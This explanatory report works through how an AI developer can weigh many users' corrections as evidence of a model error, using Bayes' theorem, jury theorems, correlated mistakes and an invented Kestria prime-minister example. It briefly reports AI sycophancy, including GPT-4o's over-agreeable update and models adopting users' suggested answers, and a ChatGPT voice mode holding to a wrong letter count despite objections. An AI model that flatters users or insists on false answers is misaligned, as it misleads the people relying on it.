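# Pooled user corrections as evidence that an AI model is wrong

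## What repeated disagreement from users can reveal

When someone disputes or rejects an answer that an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini has just given, their message is usually called *pushback*. If they also say what the right answer is, as in "that's wrong, she resigned in March and her deputy took over", the pushback counts as a *correction*. The company that runs the assistant can collect such messages from many conversations, and if hundreds of people raise the same objection to the same answer, the company has some reason to suspect the answer. The strength of this evidence is hard to judge, because people often make the same mistakes and anyone who learns that objections count has a motive to fake them.

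### One model, many conversations

A language model stores its knowledge in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. After release, the weights stay fixed until the developer replaces them. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in April 2024 that every server loads the same file, "a frozen pristine copy", and that nothing alters it afterwards (quoted in Willison, 2024).

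Correcting an assistant does not change the underlying model. The assistant may apologise and give the right answer, but the correction stays in that conversation. Some assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, which helps only that user. The next person to ask gets an answer from the same weights and quite likely the same mistake, though answers also vary with the wording of the question and are partly random. Publishing the truth elsewhere may not help either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got false claims from several chatbots both before and after writing about those claims.

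An assistant can give different users the same wrong answer. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, had journalists at 22 public broadcasters put news questions to four assistants. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that none had been and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. In fact, two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. The Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked the question in another language and got nearly the same answer.

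AI products have so many users that even an obscure error can affect many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a million of them asked about a particular fact, that would make 500 conversations a week about it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, describes the model's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". It also notes that Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that a single conversation may not reveal.

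Whether a model concedes in a single argument gives the developer little evidence of who was right. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, September 2026) describes a viral video in which ChatGPT's voice mode counted three letter e's in "seventeen", which has four, and kept to that count despite the user's repeated objections. A model may also give way to a user who is wrong, especially if it is overly agreeable, as ChatGPT was after a 2025 update that OpenAI later withdrew.

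### What the developer can see

The simplest signal is a rating. ChatGPT users can give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI uses those ratings in training. A thumbs-down shows that a user disliked the answer, but not whether it was false, rude or too long.

Written reports contain more information. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has a /feedback command for reporting problems to the company. After quality problems in spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* thanked the users who had sent feedback this way, and others who had posted specific, reproducible examples online, for making the repairs possible. Reproducible examples help because engineers can rerun them and watch the failure happen, which they can't do with a report that the tool feels worse.

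Conversation logs contain the most objections, because many people who would never fill in a form will type "no, that's not right". Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of these logs in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They used a scheme from earlier researchers with four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without correcting it, pointing out an error and explaining how to correct it, and asking for missing information. Only the second and third are pushback in the sense used here, so a developer who counted every expression of dissatisfaction as an alleged error would count far too many.

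Developers can also use logs to count *exposures*, the occasions on which a user received the answer, whether or not the user objected. The *pushback rate* is the number of objections divided by the number of exposures. Forty objections give a pushback rate of 80% if there were fifty exposures, but only 0.004% if there were a million. Developers do not read every conversation, however. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that, during an earlier run of faults in 2025, privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

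Users also complain in public. During the Claude Code trouble, Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Such complaints get attention quickly. An OpenAI employee replied to the video about "seventeen", explaining that the voice mode ran on an older model that could pass hard questions to a stronger one but had not done so in this case. The maker of the video asked why pushback from a user didn't trigger that step, and the employee conceded the point. Public complaints are unrepresentative, though, because they come from people with an audience or a grievance, and nobody knows how many interactions with the model they are drawn from.

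### Four things a complaint can be about

The simplest case is a *false claim*, which was already wrong when the model learned it and is still wrong. The count of e's is one example. The Czech broadcaster ČRo got another during the EBU study, when the assistant Perplexity answered that Czech law prohibits surrogacy. Czech law neither prohibits nor expressly permits it.

A *stale fact* is a claim that was true in the training data and has since become false. Every model has a *training cutoff*, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The journalists in the EBU study found outdated information to be one of the most common accuracy problems. In late May 2025, three assistants named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer even included the date of his death. The German broadcaster DW found Olaf Scholz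 named as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. Search tools reduce the problem but don't remove it. The evaluators traced some errors to old sources and others to answers that misreported up-to-date sources. Newer assistants may well do better on these questions, but each new model has a cutoff too.

Complaints may also come from a *fault in the serving software*, the machinery between the weights and the user. The Claude Code episode is the best-documented case. Users complained for about six weeks, and Anthropic traced the trouble to three separate changes:

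- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, to cut long delays.
- On March 26 it shipped a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the assistant went on working with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps. Users saw forgetfulness and repetition.
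- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages, limiting the length of replies. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) noted that the model's weights had not changed, so retraining it would have been the wrong repair. The changes behind the complaints reached different users at different times, so the complaints didn't match one another. Anthropic's engineers at first found them hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback, and neither staff use nor the company's tests reproduced the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) described a similar case from August and September 2025, when reports that first looked like ordinary variation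 turned out to come from three infrastructure bugs. In both years users noticed real faults that the company's tests had missed, but they were much less able to say what the faults were. Most of them were also complaining about quality in general rather than disputing a particular answer, which makes such reports harder to combine than corrections.

The remaining kind is a matter of *taste or policy*, where no answer is correct. Anthropic's March 4 change was partly of this kind. Its tests had found that less reasoning made the output slightly worse and much faster, and no experiment can settle whether the added speed justifies the loss in quality. Users said they preferred the better output by default, and the company restored it on April 7. Most users had left the new setting alone even after Anthropic made it easier to see, so their inaction was poor evidence of what they wanted. OpenAI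 reached a related conclusion from its own episode, that one default personality cannot suit everybody.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) makes the same distinction between disputes where there is a fact of the matter and disputes about taste. It adds that a doctor can suspend judgment on which of two treatments is better but cannot avoid choosing what to do, since doing nothing is also a choice. A developer setting a model's defaults is in the same position, because the model has to ship with some default. Whether a dispute is about fact or taste affects how the developer should use a count of objections. The number of people who want shorter answers is part of what the developer needs to know when deciding how long answers should be. On a factual question such as who the pope is, the number of people who say Leo is only evidence, because the cardinals' vote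 settles the answer.

### The prime minister of Kestria

This report uses an invented example from here on. Users ask an AI assistant who the prime minister of a country called Kestria is, and it answers Marta Oblin. It gives this answer 10,000 times in one week. Three hundred users object, a pushback rate of 3%, and 240 of them say the prime minister is Teo Rask.

Perhaps Oblin was prime minister when the developer gathered the training data but has since lost an election. In that case, the 240 users are right and the model's answer is out of date, as "Francis" was.

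The 240 users may instead share a misconception. Suppose Rask is Kestria's president, a mostly ceremonial post, and foreign newspapers keep calling him the country's leader. Readers of those newspapers will make the same mistake even if they have never met. This is a *correlated error*, a mistake that many users make because they share a source, a misconception or an organiser.

The third possibility is a coordinated campaign. Rask lost to Oblin, his supporters say the count was crooked, and one of them has posted instructions to ask the assistant who governs Kestria, reject the answer, and type Rask's name. The 240 accounts might belong to 240 people or to only three.

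In each case the developer receives 240 messages with the same name in them, and can't tell from the number alone which explanation is right. Other details might help, such as when the objections began, how similar the wording is, where the users live, and whether they agree about anything else. For a question as public as this one, the developer can also look up who holds the office, and needs the messages only to know which of the model's many answers to check. The developer has to rely more on the number of objections when the fact is obscure and no good reference is available.

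A single objection would have been weak evidence under any of the three explanations. Users misremember, joke, and test whether the assistant will give way, so an answer that thousands of people see will attract a few objections even if it is correct. Many objections can be strong evidence if they are *independent*, meaning that, given the truth about the answer, one user's objection does not make another's more or less likely. People who err separately tend to make different mistakes, so 240 of them would be unlikely to settle on Rask by accident. The philosopher David Christensen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an extreme example. Someone who has thought about a claim for ten minutes learns that 1,000 people, most of them cleverer and better informed, have thought hard about it and have independently and unanimously concluded that it is false. That person should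 give up the claim. Kestria's 240 objections are much weaker evidence, because nobody knows how well informed the users are or whether they are independent, and 9,700 other exposures brought no objection. The *likelihood ratio* measures this difference in strength. It is how many times more probable the observed pushback is if the answer is wrong than if it is right.

### From message to repair

After receiving those 240 messages, a developer has to take several steps before the model gives the right name. In an easy case, the developer can skip most of them, since a quick check of an official record may be enough.

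1. Work out how far a given number of objections, out of a given number of exposures, should raise the probability that the answer is wrong.
2. Ask whether the users could all be making the same mistake.
3. Find the corrections in the conversation logs, among all the rephrased questions and changes of subject.
4. Allow for the *selection effect*, the distortion that arises because the users who object differ from those who stay silent.
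5. Group complaints about the same answer without exposing anyone's private conversation.
6. Check whether the fact changed after the training cutoff.
7. Give more influence to people whose earlier corrections turned out to be right.
8. See whether the correction has support among people who usually disagree with one another.
9. Consider how an organised campaign would go about imitating independent disagreement.
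10. Look for faked corrections, and limit the effect of any that get through.
11. Confirm the error, find out whether it lies in the weights or in the software around them, repair it, and test that the repair has worked without breaking something else.

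## How the number of objections changes the probability of an error

Suppose a developer believes, before any user objects, that 5% of its assistant's answers on some subject are wrong. Suppose also that 4% of users object when an answer is wrong and 1% object when it is right. These numbers are invented, and the results depend heavily on them.

### Updating on one user

If 10,000 such answers are each shown to one user, the 500 wrong answers draw 20 objections and the 9,500 right answers draw 95. So 20 of the 115 objections, or about 17%, concern a wrong answer. One user's objection therefore raises the probability of an error from 5% to 17%, but the objection is still probably mistaken, because right answers far outnumber wrong ones.

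Bayes' theorem gives the same result in a form that extends to many users:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *prior* odds of an error, before any objection, are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is 4% divided by 1%, or 4. Multiplying the two gives odds of 4 to 19, which is again a probability of about 17% (4/23). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains the ratio with medical tests, where it is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. User objections, treated as a test for errors, miss 96% of them. Concluding that a disputed answer is 80% likely to be wrong because wrong answers draw four times as many objections ignores the prior odds, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

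A user who doesn't object also provides evidence. Users stay silent 96% of the time when the answer is wrong and 99% of the time when it is right, so silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.97, and one silent user lowers the probability of an error from 5% to 4.9%. Textbooks list "nobody has shown that it's false, so it's true" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) defends some versions of it as legitimate reasoning and describes the textbook examples as merely weak. One silent user makes for a very weak argument of this kind, but a thousand make for a much stronger one.

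The 17% applies when the developer checks a particular user and finds that they objected. Hearing that at least one of a thousand people who saw the answer objected is almost no evidence of an error, because a right answer would draw at least one objection from that many users more than 99.99% of the time. A single screenshot of a complaint posted online is usually this weak kind of evidence.

Researchers have applied the same standard to single conversations. *BASIL* (2025) uses it to separate a model's reasonable response to what a user says from sycophancy, meaning excessive deference to the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, also take Bayes' rule as the ideal, but point out that usually nobody in a conversation knows how informative the user is. Their experiments suggest that models handle this badly. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's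 suggested answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. The suggestion was correct in half of the test questions, so Opus 5's low rates don't by themselves show better judgment. Developers are better placed than the model to judge how informative users are, because they can count what many users did.

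### A thousand exposures

If users are independent, the developer can multiply their likelihood ratios together. For *h* objections among *n* exposures:

likelihood ratio = (0.04 / 0.01)^h × (0.96 / 0.99)^(n − h)

With 1,000 exposures and a 5% prior, this gives:

| Objections | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.5% |
| 22 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 24 | 25 | 57% |
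| 26 | 430 | 96% |
| 40 | 180 billion (about 10^11) | practically 100% |

A wrong answer should have drawn about forty objections and a right one about ten. Twenty objections therefore leave the developer more confident in the answer than before anyone complained, because a right answer is more likely than a wrong one to draw that number. The break-even point is about 22 objections, or 2.2% of users. One objection is as strong a sign of an error as 45 users' silence is of a correct answer, so the evidence favours an error once more than one user in 46 objects.

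The raw count of objections can mislead badly. Forty objections among 1,000 exposures are overwhelming evidence of an error on these assumptions, but forty among 10,000 are overwhelming evidence that the answer is right, since even right answers normally draw a hundred. The rate alone isn't quite enough either. Two objections among 50 exposures give the same 4% rate as forty among 1,000, but their likelihood ratio is less than 4. A rate above the break-even point is evidence of an error, and a rate below it is evidence that the answer is right. At a given rate, more exposures make that evidence stronger.

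Drug regulators also face this problem. The US FDA publishes reports of suspected side effects but warns that they cannot show how often a side effect occurs. In a disclaimer quoted by the law firm Reed Smith, the FDA explains that many cases go unreported and that the reports don't include how often people use the product. An AI developer can at least get usage figures from its conversation logs.

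### How far to trust the 4% and the 1%

The likelihood ratio of 180 billion is suspect because it was calculated as if both objection rates were known exactly. If right answers on this subject draw objections from 3% of users, instead of the 1% the developer assumed, 40 objections in 1,000 exposures have a likelihood ratio of about 5, and the probability of an error is 20%.

Kestria's pushback rate of 3% is above the break-even point, and over 10,000 exposures the formula gives a likelihood ratio of about 10^51. This is implausibly high because the calculation assumes that users are independent, and so ignores the possibility that a misleading newspaper report or an organised campaign prompted many of them to object. If such an influence produces at least this many objections to even one in a hundred correct answers, the likelihood ratio for a count this high can't be more than 100.

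Real rates are hard to find, but the best available ones suggest that a likelihood ratio of 4 is too high for a single objection. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined replies in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, in which the assistant challenged or endorsed a user's claim. An AI judge rated whether the assistant's position was correct. When the assistant challenged the claim, 19% of users pushed back if the assistant was right and 24% if it was wrong. When it endorsed the claim, the figures were 7% and 12%. A second AI judge, rating a smaller set of challenges, produced a wider gap of 14% against 27%. These figures give likelihood ratios between about 1.2 and 1.9, so one objection would raise a 5% prior to between 6% and 9%.

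These are rough numbers. They cover only users who sent another message, and people who have just committed themselves to a claim may not behave like people asking an ordinary question. The two judges also agreed only moderately about which positions were correct, and random mistakes in those judgments make the gap look smaller than it is, so the true ratios may be higher. Still, whether the assistant contradicted the user made more difference than whether it was right. After a challenge, 20.5% of users pushed back, compared with 8.2% after an endorsement, so a count of objections partly measures how often an answer annoys people.

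Many weak reports can together be strong evidence. At the endorsement rates, 120 objections among 1,000 replies would have a likelihood ratio of about nine million if the rates were exact and the users independent. Neither assumption is safe, so a developer should treat the rates themselves as uncertain. Romeijn and Atkinson do this for voting in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*. They start with every level of voter reliability equally probable, then use the votes to revise both that estimate and the verdict.

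### Condorcet's jury

Their paper builds on a theorem about majority votes that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the theorem assumes that a group chooses between two options, one of them correct. It also assumes that the members are independent and that each has the same probability of voting correctly, which is greater than one half. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and this probability approaches certainty.

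Take 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, so its probability of being right is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 51, 52 and so on up to 101 correct votes:

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k), for k = 51 to 101

If 101 independent voters choose between two options and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.979. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) gives this figure, along with 0.753 for 11 such voters and 0.926 for 51. The probability rises much more slowly when voters are barely better than chance. If each is right 51% of the time, the majority of even 1,001 voters is right only about 74% of the time. When each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With 101 voters who are each right 40% of the time, the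 majority is right about once in fifty votes.

The 0.979 is the probability before anyone has voted. Once the votes are in, the probability depends on the margin. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) shows that opposing votes cancel out when all the voters are equally reliable, so a 507–493 vote, with a margin of 14, is slightly better evidence than a 12–0 vote. If the 101 voters split 51–50, and both options were equally probable to begin with, the winning side is only 60% likely to be right.

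There is no good way to count objections as votes like a jury's. If silence counts as a vote for the answer, then 96% of users vote for a wrong answer, and a majority approves everything the assistant says. If only objections count as votes, every disputed answer is rejected unanimously. Jurors have to give a verdict even if they don't feel strongly, whereas users choose whether to object. Most never do, perhaps because they don't know the truth or stopped reading after the first line. Some kinds of people are also more willing to object than others.

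Bayes' theorem handles this better than majority voting does. List also considers the case where voters are better at recognising one option than the other. Opposing votes then no longer cancel, so the total number of votes matters as well as the margin. The formula for *h* objections has the same structure. It works even if most users don't object to a wrong answer, as long as more of them object to wrong answers than to right ones and the developer knows roughly how many more.

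The theorem's restriction to two options is the easiest to remove. List and Goodin prove a version for any number of options in which the one with the most votes wins. Each voter must be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, but can be right less than half the time. If each of 101 voters has a 35% chance of choosing the right option out of five, and chances of 20%, 15%, 15% and 15% of choosing the wrong ones, the right option wins with a probability of 0.974. That is almost as high as the probability for the voters who were right 60% of the time about two options, because the errors are split among four wrong options.

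### Agreement on one name

Scattered mistakes are also why a developer can learn more from a correction than from a bare "you're wrong". Suppose twenty Kestrian politicians other than Marta Oblin are equally likely in advance to be prime minister. Users who object to a wrong answer name the right person 80% of the time and otherwise pick at random from the other nineteen. Users who object to a right answer pick at random from all twenty. The 5% prior and the objection rates of 4% and 1% stay the same.

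The first user to name Teo Rask raises the probability of an error to 17%, exactly as a bare objection would, because some name had to come first. The second user makes the difference:

- If both users say only that the answer is wrong, the probability of an error is 46%.
- If both name Rask, it is 92%.
- If they name different people, it is 24%.

Two corrections that contradict each other are weaker evidence than two bare objections, since at least one of the users must be mistaken.

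Naming an alternative adds no evidence when only one alternative exists. If the assistant says that Kestria has a king, "wrong" and "it has no king" mean the same thing. Agreement among objectors also loses most of its value as evidence when one wrong answer is especially attractive. Suppose newspapers call President Rask the country's leader, so 80% of mistaken objectors name him as prime minister. A correction naming Rask was 64 times as probable if he was prime minister as it was if Oblin was (3.2% against 0.05%), but now it is only 4 times as probable.

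For the same reason, 240 users agreeing on Rask shows only that their objections weren't independent mistakes. If Oblin is prime minister and the objectors picked names at random, about 15 of the 300 would have named Rask.

Disagreement among users can mislead too, especially about numbers. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe in *Jury Theorems* that people seldom recognise a very specific truth, such as having eaten exactly 139 corn flakes for breakfast, because any such figure seems unlikely. If the assistant gets Kestria's population wrong, users may offer dozens of different corrections, few of them exactly right. The developer would do better to check whether the corrections fall in the same range, for example, all well above the assistant's figure.

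### Textbook facts and recent events

The same objections should worry a developer more when the answer was already more likely to be wrong. An assistant is hardly ever wrong about the chemical symbol for gold, so the prior probability of an error might be 0.1%. It might be 25% for the name of a country's head of government if the country has held an election since the training cutoff. One objection with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises these probabilities to 0.4% and 57%.

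A lower prior requires more evidence. In List's calculations, with voters who are each right 60% of the time, reaching 99% confidence takes a margin of 15 votes if the prior is 25% and 29 votes if it is 0.1%. The numbers are much closer in the example with 1,000 exposures, where 26 objections are enough for the prime minister and 30 for gold. But that calculation again treats the objection rates as exactly known. If right answers might draw objections from 3% of users, 40 objections have a likelihood ratio of only about 5. The probability of an error is then about 61% for the prime minister and under 0.5% for gold.

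A developer can estimate the prior by checking a few hundred of the assistant's answers about office-holders against official records and using the share that are wrong. It should do this separately for countries that have voted since the cutoff, because an average over all countries would understate the chance that the answer about Kestria is wrong.

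## When many users share the same mistake

In September 1990 the American columnist Marilyn vos Savant answered a reader's puzzle in *Parade* magazine. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car and the other two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant swap for the remaining door. Vos Savant said the contestant should swap. *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991) reports her estimate that 10,000 letters followed, the great majority disagreeing with her. A professor at Georgetown University asked, "How many irate mathematicians are needed to get you to change your mind?" Close to 1,000 of the critical letters were signed with a PhD.

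She was right. The contestant's first door hides the car one time in three. The host can always find a goat to reveal, so revealing one doesn't change those odds, and the remaining door must hide the car two times in three. Her critics thought that two closed doors meant a 50% chance for each. In *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host*, Weiner quotes a later column in which vos Savant reported that 92% of the letters from the general public and 65% of those from universities were against her answer, but added that math answers aren't determined by votes.

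The letters are a large-scale example of correlated error. Their writers also agreed on the same wrong figure, so checking whether they agreed on one alternative would have made the case against her look stronger.

A few critics had a better objection. Her wording didn't say that the host must always offer the swap, and if he offers it only to contestants who have already picked the car, swapping always loses. Tierney reports that vos Savant accepted this point but said her professorial critics had never raised it. Weiner did raise it, and assumes that his letter "was lost in the noise" of the thousands of others. A developer who lumps together all the objections to an answer can lose a valid one in the same way.

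### Where shared mistakes come from

The puzzle misleads people who have never discussed it. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018), a review of the research, cites a cross-cultural study in which 79% to 87% of people kept their first door. Most people also believe that the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the car. The common cause is a habit of reasoning, so a developer could receive the same mistaken correction, in different words, from unconnected users on several continents.

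More often the common cause is a piece of information. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and stops them from talking to each other. The economists can still all be wrong, because they read the same misleading bank figures or rely on the same faulty theory. A news report or viral post that calls President Rask the leader of Kestria would mislead users in the same way.

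People also copy one another, sometimes for good reasons. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, describe research on *cascades*, in which people decide one after another and can see what others chose. If the first few people make the same choice, it can be rational for the next person to follow them and ignore their own knowledge. A user who vaguely remembers that Oblin won the election, but has just read fifty complaints that the assistant gets Kestria wrong, might reasonably join in, and their complaint would add no new information about Kestria.

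Who is connected to whom also matters. In Braha and de Aguiar's simulations, people had no information of their own and changed their votes after encountering others. Networks dominated by a few well-connected people produced more strongly correlated votes and less accurate majorities than networks with mostly local connections.

A newer reason that users share a mistake is that they got it from another AI system. If a rival assistant names Rask as prime minister, thousands of people may correct this one with that name, and all their corrections then depend on one model's output. Consulting several assistants first helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites an audit in which nine leading models, used as judges, were worth only about two independent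 votes.

All of these can happen without anyone trying to mislead the developer. A later section covers organised campaigns, in which people deliberately submit matching corrections.

### The effective number of users

Statisticians have a standard way to express how much correlation shrinks a sample. If *n* users have an average correlation of *r* with one another, then:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

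A correlation of 0 means one user's mistakes don't help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means users always make mistakes together. With 1,000 users and a correlation of 0.05, the effective number of independent users is 1,000 / 50.95, or about 20. Ten thousand users would also count as about 20, because the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 20 at this correlation.

Even a correlation as small as 0.05 can come from quite a strong influence. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a model in which each voter follows a single opinion leader with some probability and otherwise uses their own judgment. If the leader is exactly as reliable as the voters, the correlation between two voters is the square of that probability, so a correlation of 0.05 means that each voter follows the leader about 22% of the time.

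The effective number describes the variance of an average. The average of 1,000 answers with this correlation varies as much as the average of 20 independent answers. The effective number is therefore useful for estimating something like a typical rating, but it doesn't generally apply to likelihood ratios, or even to majority votes. Suppose the voters and the leader in Karge's model are each right 60% of the time about a question with two possible answers. A majority of 20 independent voters would be right about 81% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. A majority of 1,000 voters who each follow the leader 22% of the time would be right only about 61% of the time. When the leader is wrong, each voter has only a 47% chance of being right, so the majority is nearly always wrong too.

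Correlation doesn't always hurt a majority's accuracy this much. Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel of three advisers, each right 70% of the time, whose correlation is about 0.52. The panel's majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more often than the 78.4% for three independent advisers. A majority's accuracy depends on the whole pattern of who errs with whom, and the average correlation leaves out most of that pattern.

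A developer therefore can't correct the calculation for 1,000 exposures by treating them as 20. The strength of the evidence depends on how reliable whatever the users have in common is. If all 240 users who named Rask had read that name on the Kestrian government's website, their corrections would be almost perfectly correlated and almost certainly right.

### A ceiling on the evidence

Suppose that 2% of the assistant's right answers contradict a widespread misconception, and that each of these draws at least as many matching corrections as the developer has just received. The probability of receiving that many is then at most 1 if the answer is wrong and at least 0.02 if it is right, so the likelihood ratio is at most 50, however many users send the same correction. If the prior probability that the answer is wrong is 5%, the corrections can raise the odds from 1:19 to at most 50:19, which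 is a probability of about 72%.

The ceiling hardly matters when there are few objections. The next table uses the earlier example, in which 4% of users object to a wrong answer and 1% to a right one, with 1,000 exposures and a 5% prior. The last column assumes that 2% of right answers contradict a misconception that leads users to object as often as they would to a wrong answer and to name the same alternative.

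| Matching corrections | Probability of an error if users are independent | Probability of an error if 2% of right answers meet a misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 7% | 7% |
| 24 | 57% | 47% |
| 26 | 96% | 70% |
| 40 | practically 100% | 72% |

The developer's view changes completely between 22 and 26 corrections but barely changes between 26 and 40. Another thousand corrections would add nothing, so the developer would learn far more by looking up the answer.

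The rarer misconceptions are, the higher the probability of an error can rise. If only one right answer in a thousand contradicts a widespread misconception, the same 5% prior can rise to 98%, but if one in ten does, it can't rise above 34%. The limit also depends on the prior. With a 2% rate of misconceptions, the probability of an error can reach 94% for a head of government whose country has voted since the training cutoff (a 25% prior), but not even 5% for the chemical symbol for gold (a 0.1% prior). These limits assume that every wrong answer would draw so many corrections. If only half would, the likelihood ratio at the same 2% rate is at most 25, and the 5% prior rises to no more than 57%.

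The 2% is invented, and a developer would have to measure the real figure. It could take past answers on similar subjects that drew this many matching corrections and check them against good references. The share that were wrong is a direct estimate of the probability the developer wants, so it doesn't need to calculate a likelihood ratio for this purpose.

Voting theory has a similar limit. According to Braha and de Aguiar, Boland and colleagues showed in 1989 that one highly influential source can cap a majority's accuracy no matter how many people vote.

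### Fallible crowds

Condorcet's theorem implies that large groups are far more reliable than real electorates are. If 100,000 independent voters are each right 51% of the time, their majority is right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. Dietrich and Spiekermann attribute this overestimate to the assumption that voters are independent. They prove a theorem without that assumption, in which "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

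They redefine the problem that voters face to include both the correct answer and every circumstance that affects more than one voter, such as shared evidence, a shared theory, or weather that gives everybody a headache. They assume that once all of these are fixed, the voters' remaining mistakes are independent. This is a much weaker assumption than Condorcet's, which fixes only the correct answer.

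Some problems are easy, meaning that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and others are difficult, meaning that each voter is more likely to be wrong. As a group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right about easy problems and wrong about difficult ones. Its overall accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems that are easy (plus half the share on which voters are equally likely to be right or wrong). If 80% of problems are easy and 20% are difficult, the majority's accuracy levels off at 80%, however many voters are added.

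Larger groups do better than smaller ones only if voters face easy problems at least as often as equally difficult ones. For instance, problems on which each voter is right 70% of the time must be at least as common as problems on which each is right 30% of the time. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann that fails this condition, half of all problems are very easy, so each voter is right 99% of the time, and the other half are slightly difficult, so each is right 49% of the time. One voter is right 74% of the time overall, but a huge group is right only half the time because its majority gets every difficult problem wrong.

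Disputed AI answers may not meet this condition. Most factual questions may well be easy for people, but they are also easy for AI models, and right answers to easy questions attract few objections. The answers that attract hundreds of objections could include an unusually large share of difficult problems like vos Savant's. A crowd of users could then be right about most questions but wrong about many of the answers it disputes.

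Being in the majority is still some evidence of being right if dependence among voters is moderate. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (2022) uses jury theorems to find the lowest accuracy a group could have. With moderate dependence, even that minimum is higher than the average member's accuracy.

### Suspicious unanimity

Correlation makes it much more common for everyone to agree on a wrong answer. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 AI advisers, each right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers. They added a random influence shared by all the advisers, with a correlation that set its strength relative to each adviser's own luck, and ran 400,000 questions at each setting. Fourteen independent advisers would all be wrong about once in 20 million questions. At a correlation of 0.2 this happened about once in 2,000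 questions, and at 0.5 about once in 66. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong.

The correlated panels also disagreed less. Independent advisers of this quality should split, with at least two on each side, on about 95% of questions, but advisers with a correlation of 0.5 split on only 63%. Too little disagreement can therefore be a sign that people are not judging independently, although easy questions also produce little disagreement.

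When a systematic failure is possible, overwhelming agreement can be less reassuring than agreement with a few exceptions. Sasahara and colleagues, citing 2016 work by Gunn and others, call this the "paradox of unanimity". In the Kestria example, 80% of the people who object to a wrong answer name the right politician, and the rest pick at random. People who object to a right answer normally pick at random from twenty names. But suppose that for 2% of right answers, something makes every objector give the same wrong name.

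If three objectors all give the same name, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 23 in favour of an error. The ratio falls to about 5 for ten objectors and about 0.6 for twenty, so agreement among all twenty is evidence that the assistant was right. Twenty people correcting a real mistake would all give the same name only about 1% of the time, because some of them would usually misremember. Sixteen people naming Rask and four naming other politicians would be far stronger evidence of an error.

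The effect disappears if real corrections can be unanimous too. If Rask's inauguration led every news bulletin in the country, hardly anyone would misremember his name, and the developer should expect twenty matching corrections. Of the 300 objectors, 240 (80%) named Rask, so on these assumptions their level of agreement isn't suspicious. A campaign or a misleading newspaper could still produce the same share.

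### Users who checked and users who only repeated

Philosophers have argued about how much opinions should count when they depend on each other. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* quotes two who disagree about much else but agree that independence matters. Adam Elga holds that another opinion should sway someone only to the extent that it is independent of those they have already considered, and calls this "completely uncontroversial". Thomas Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence".

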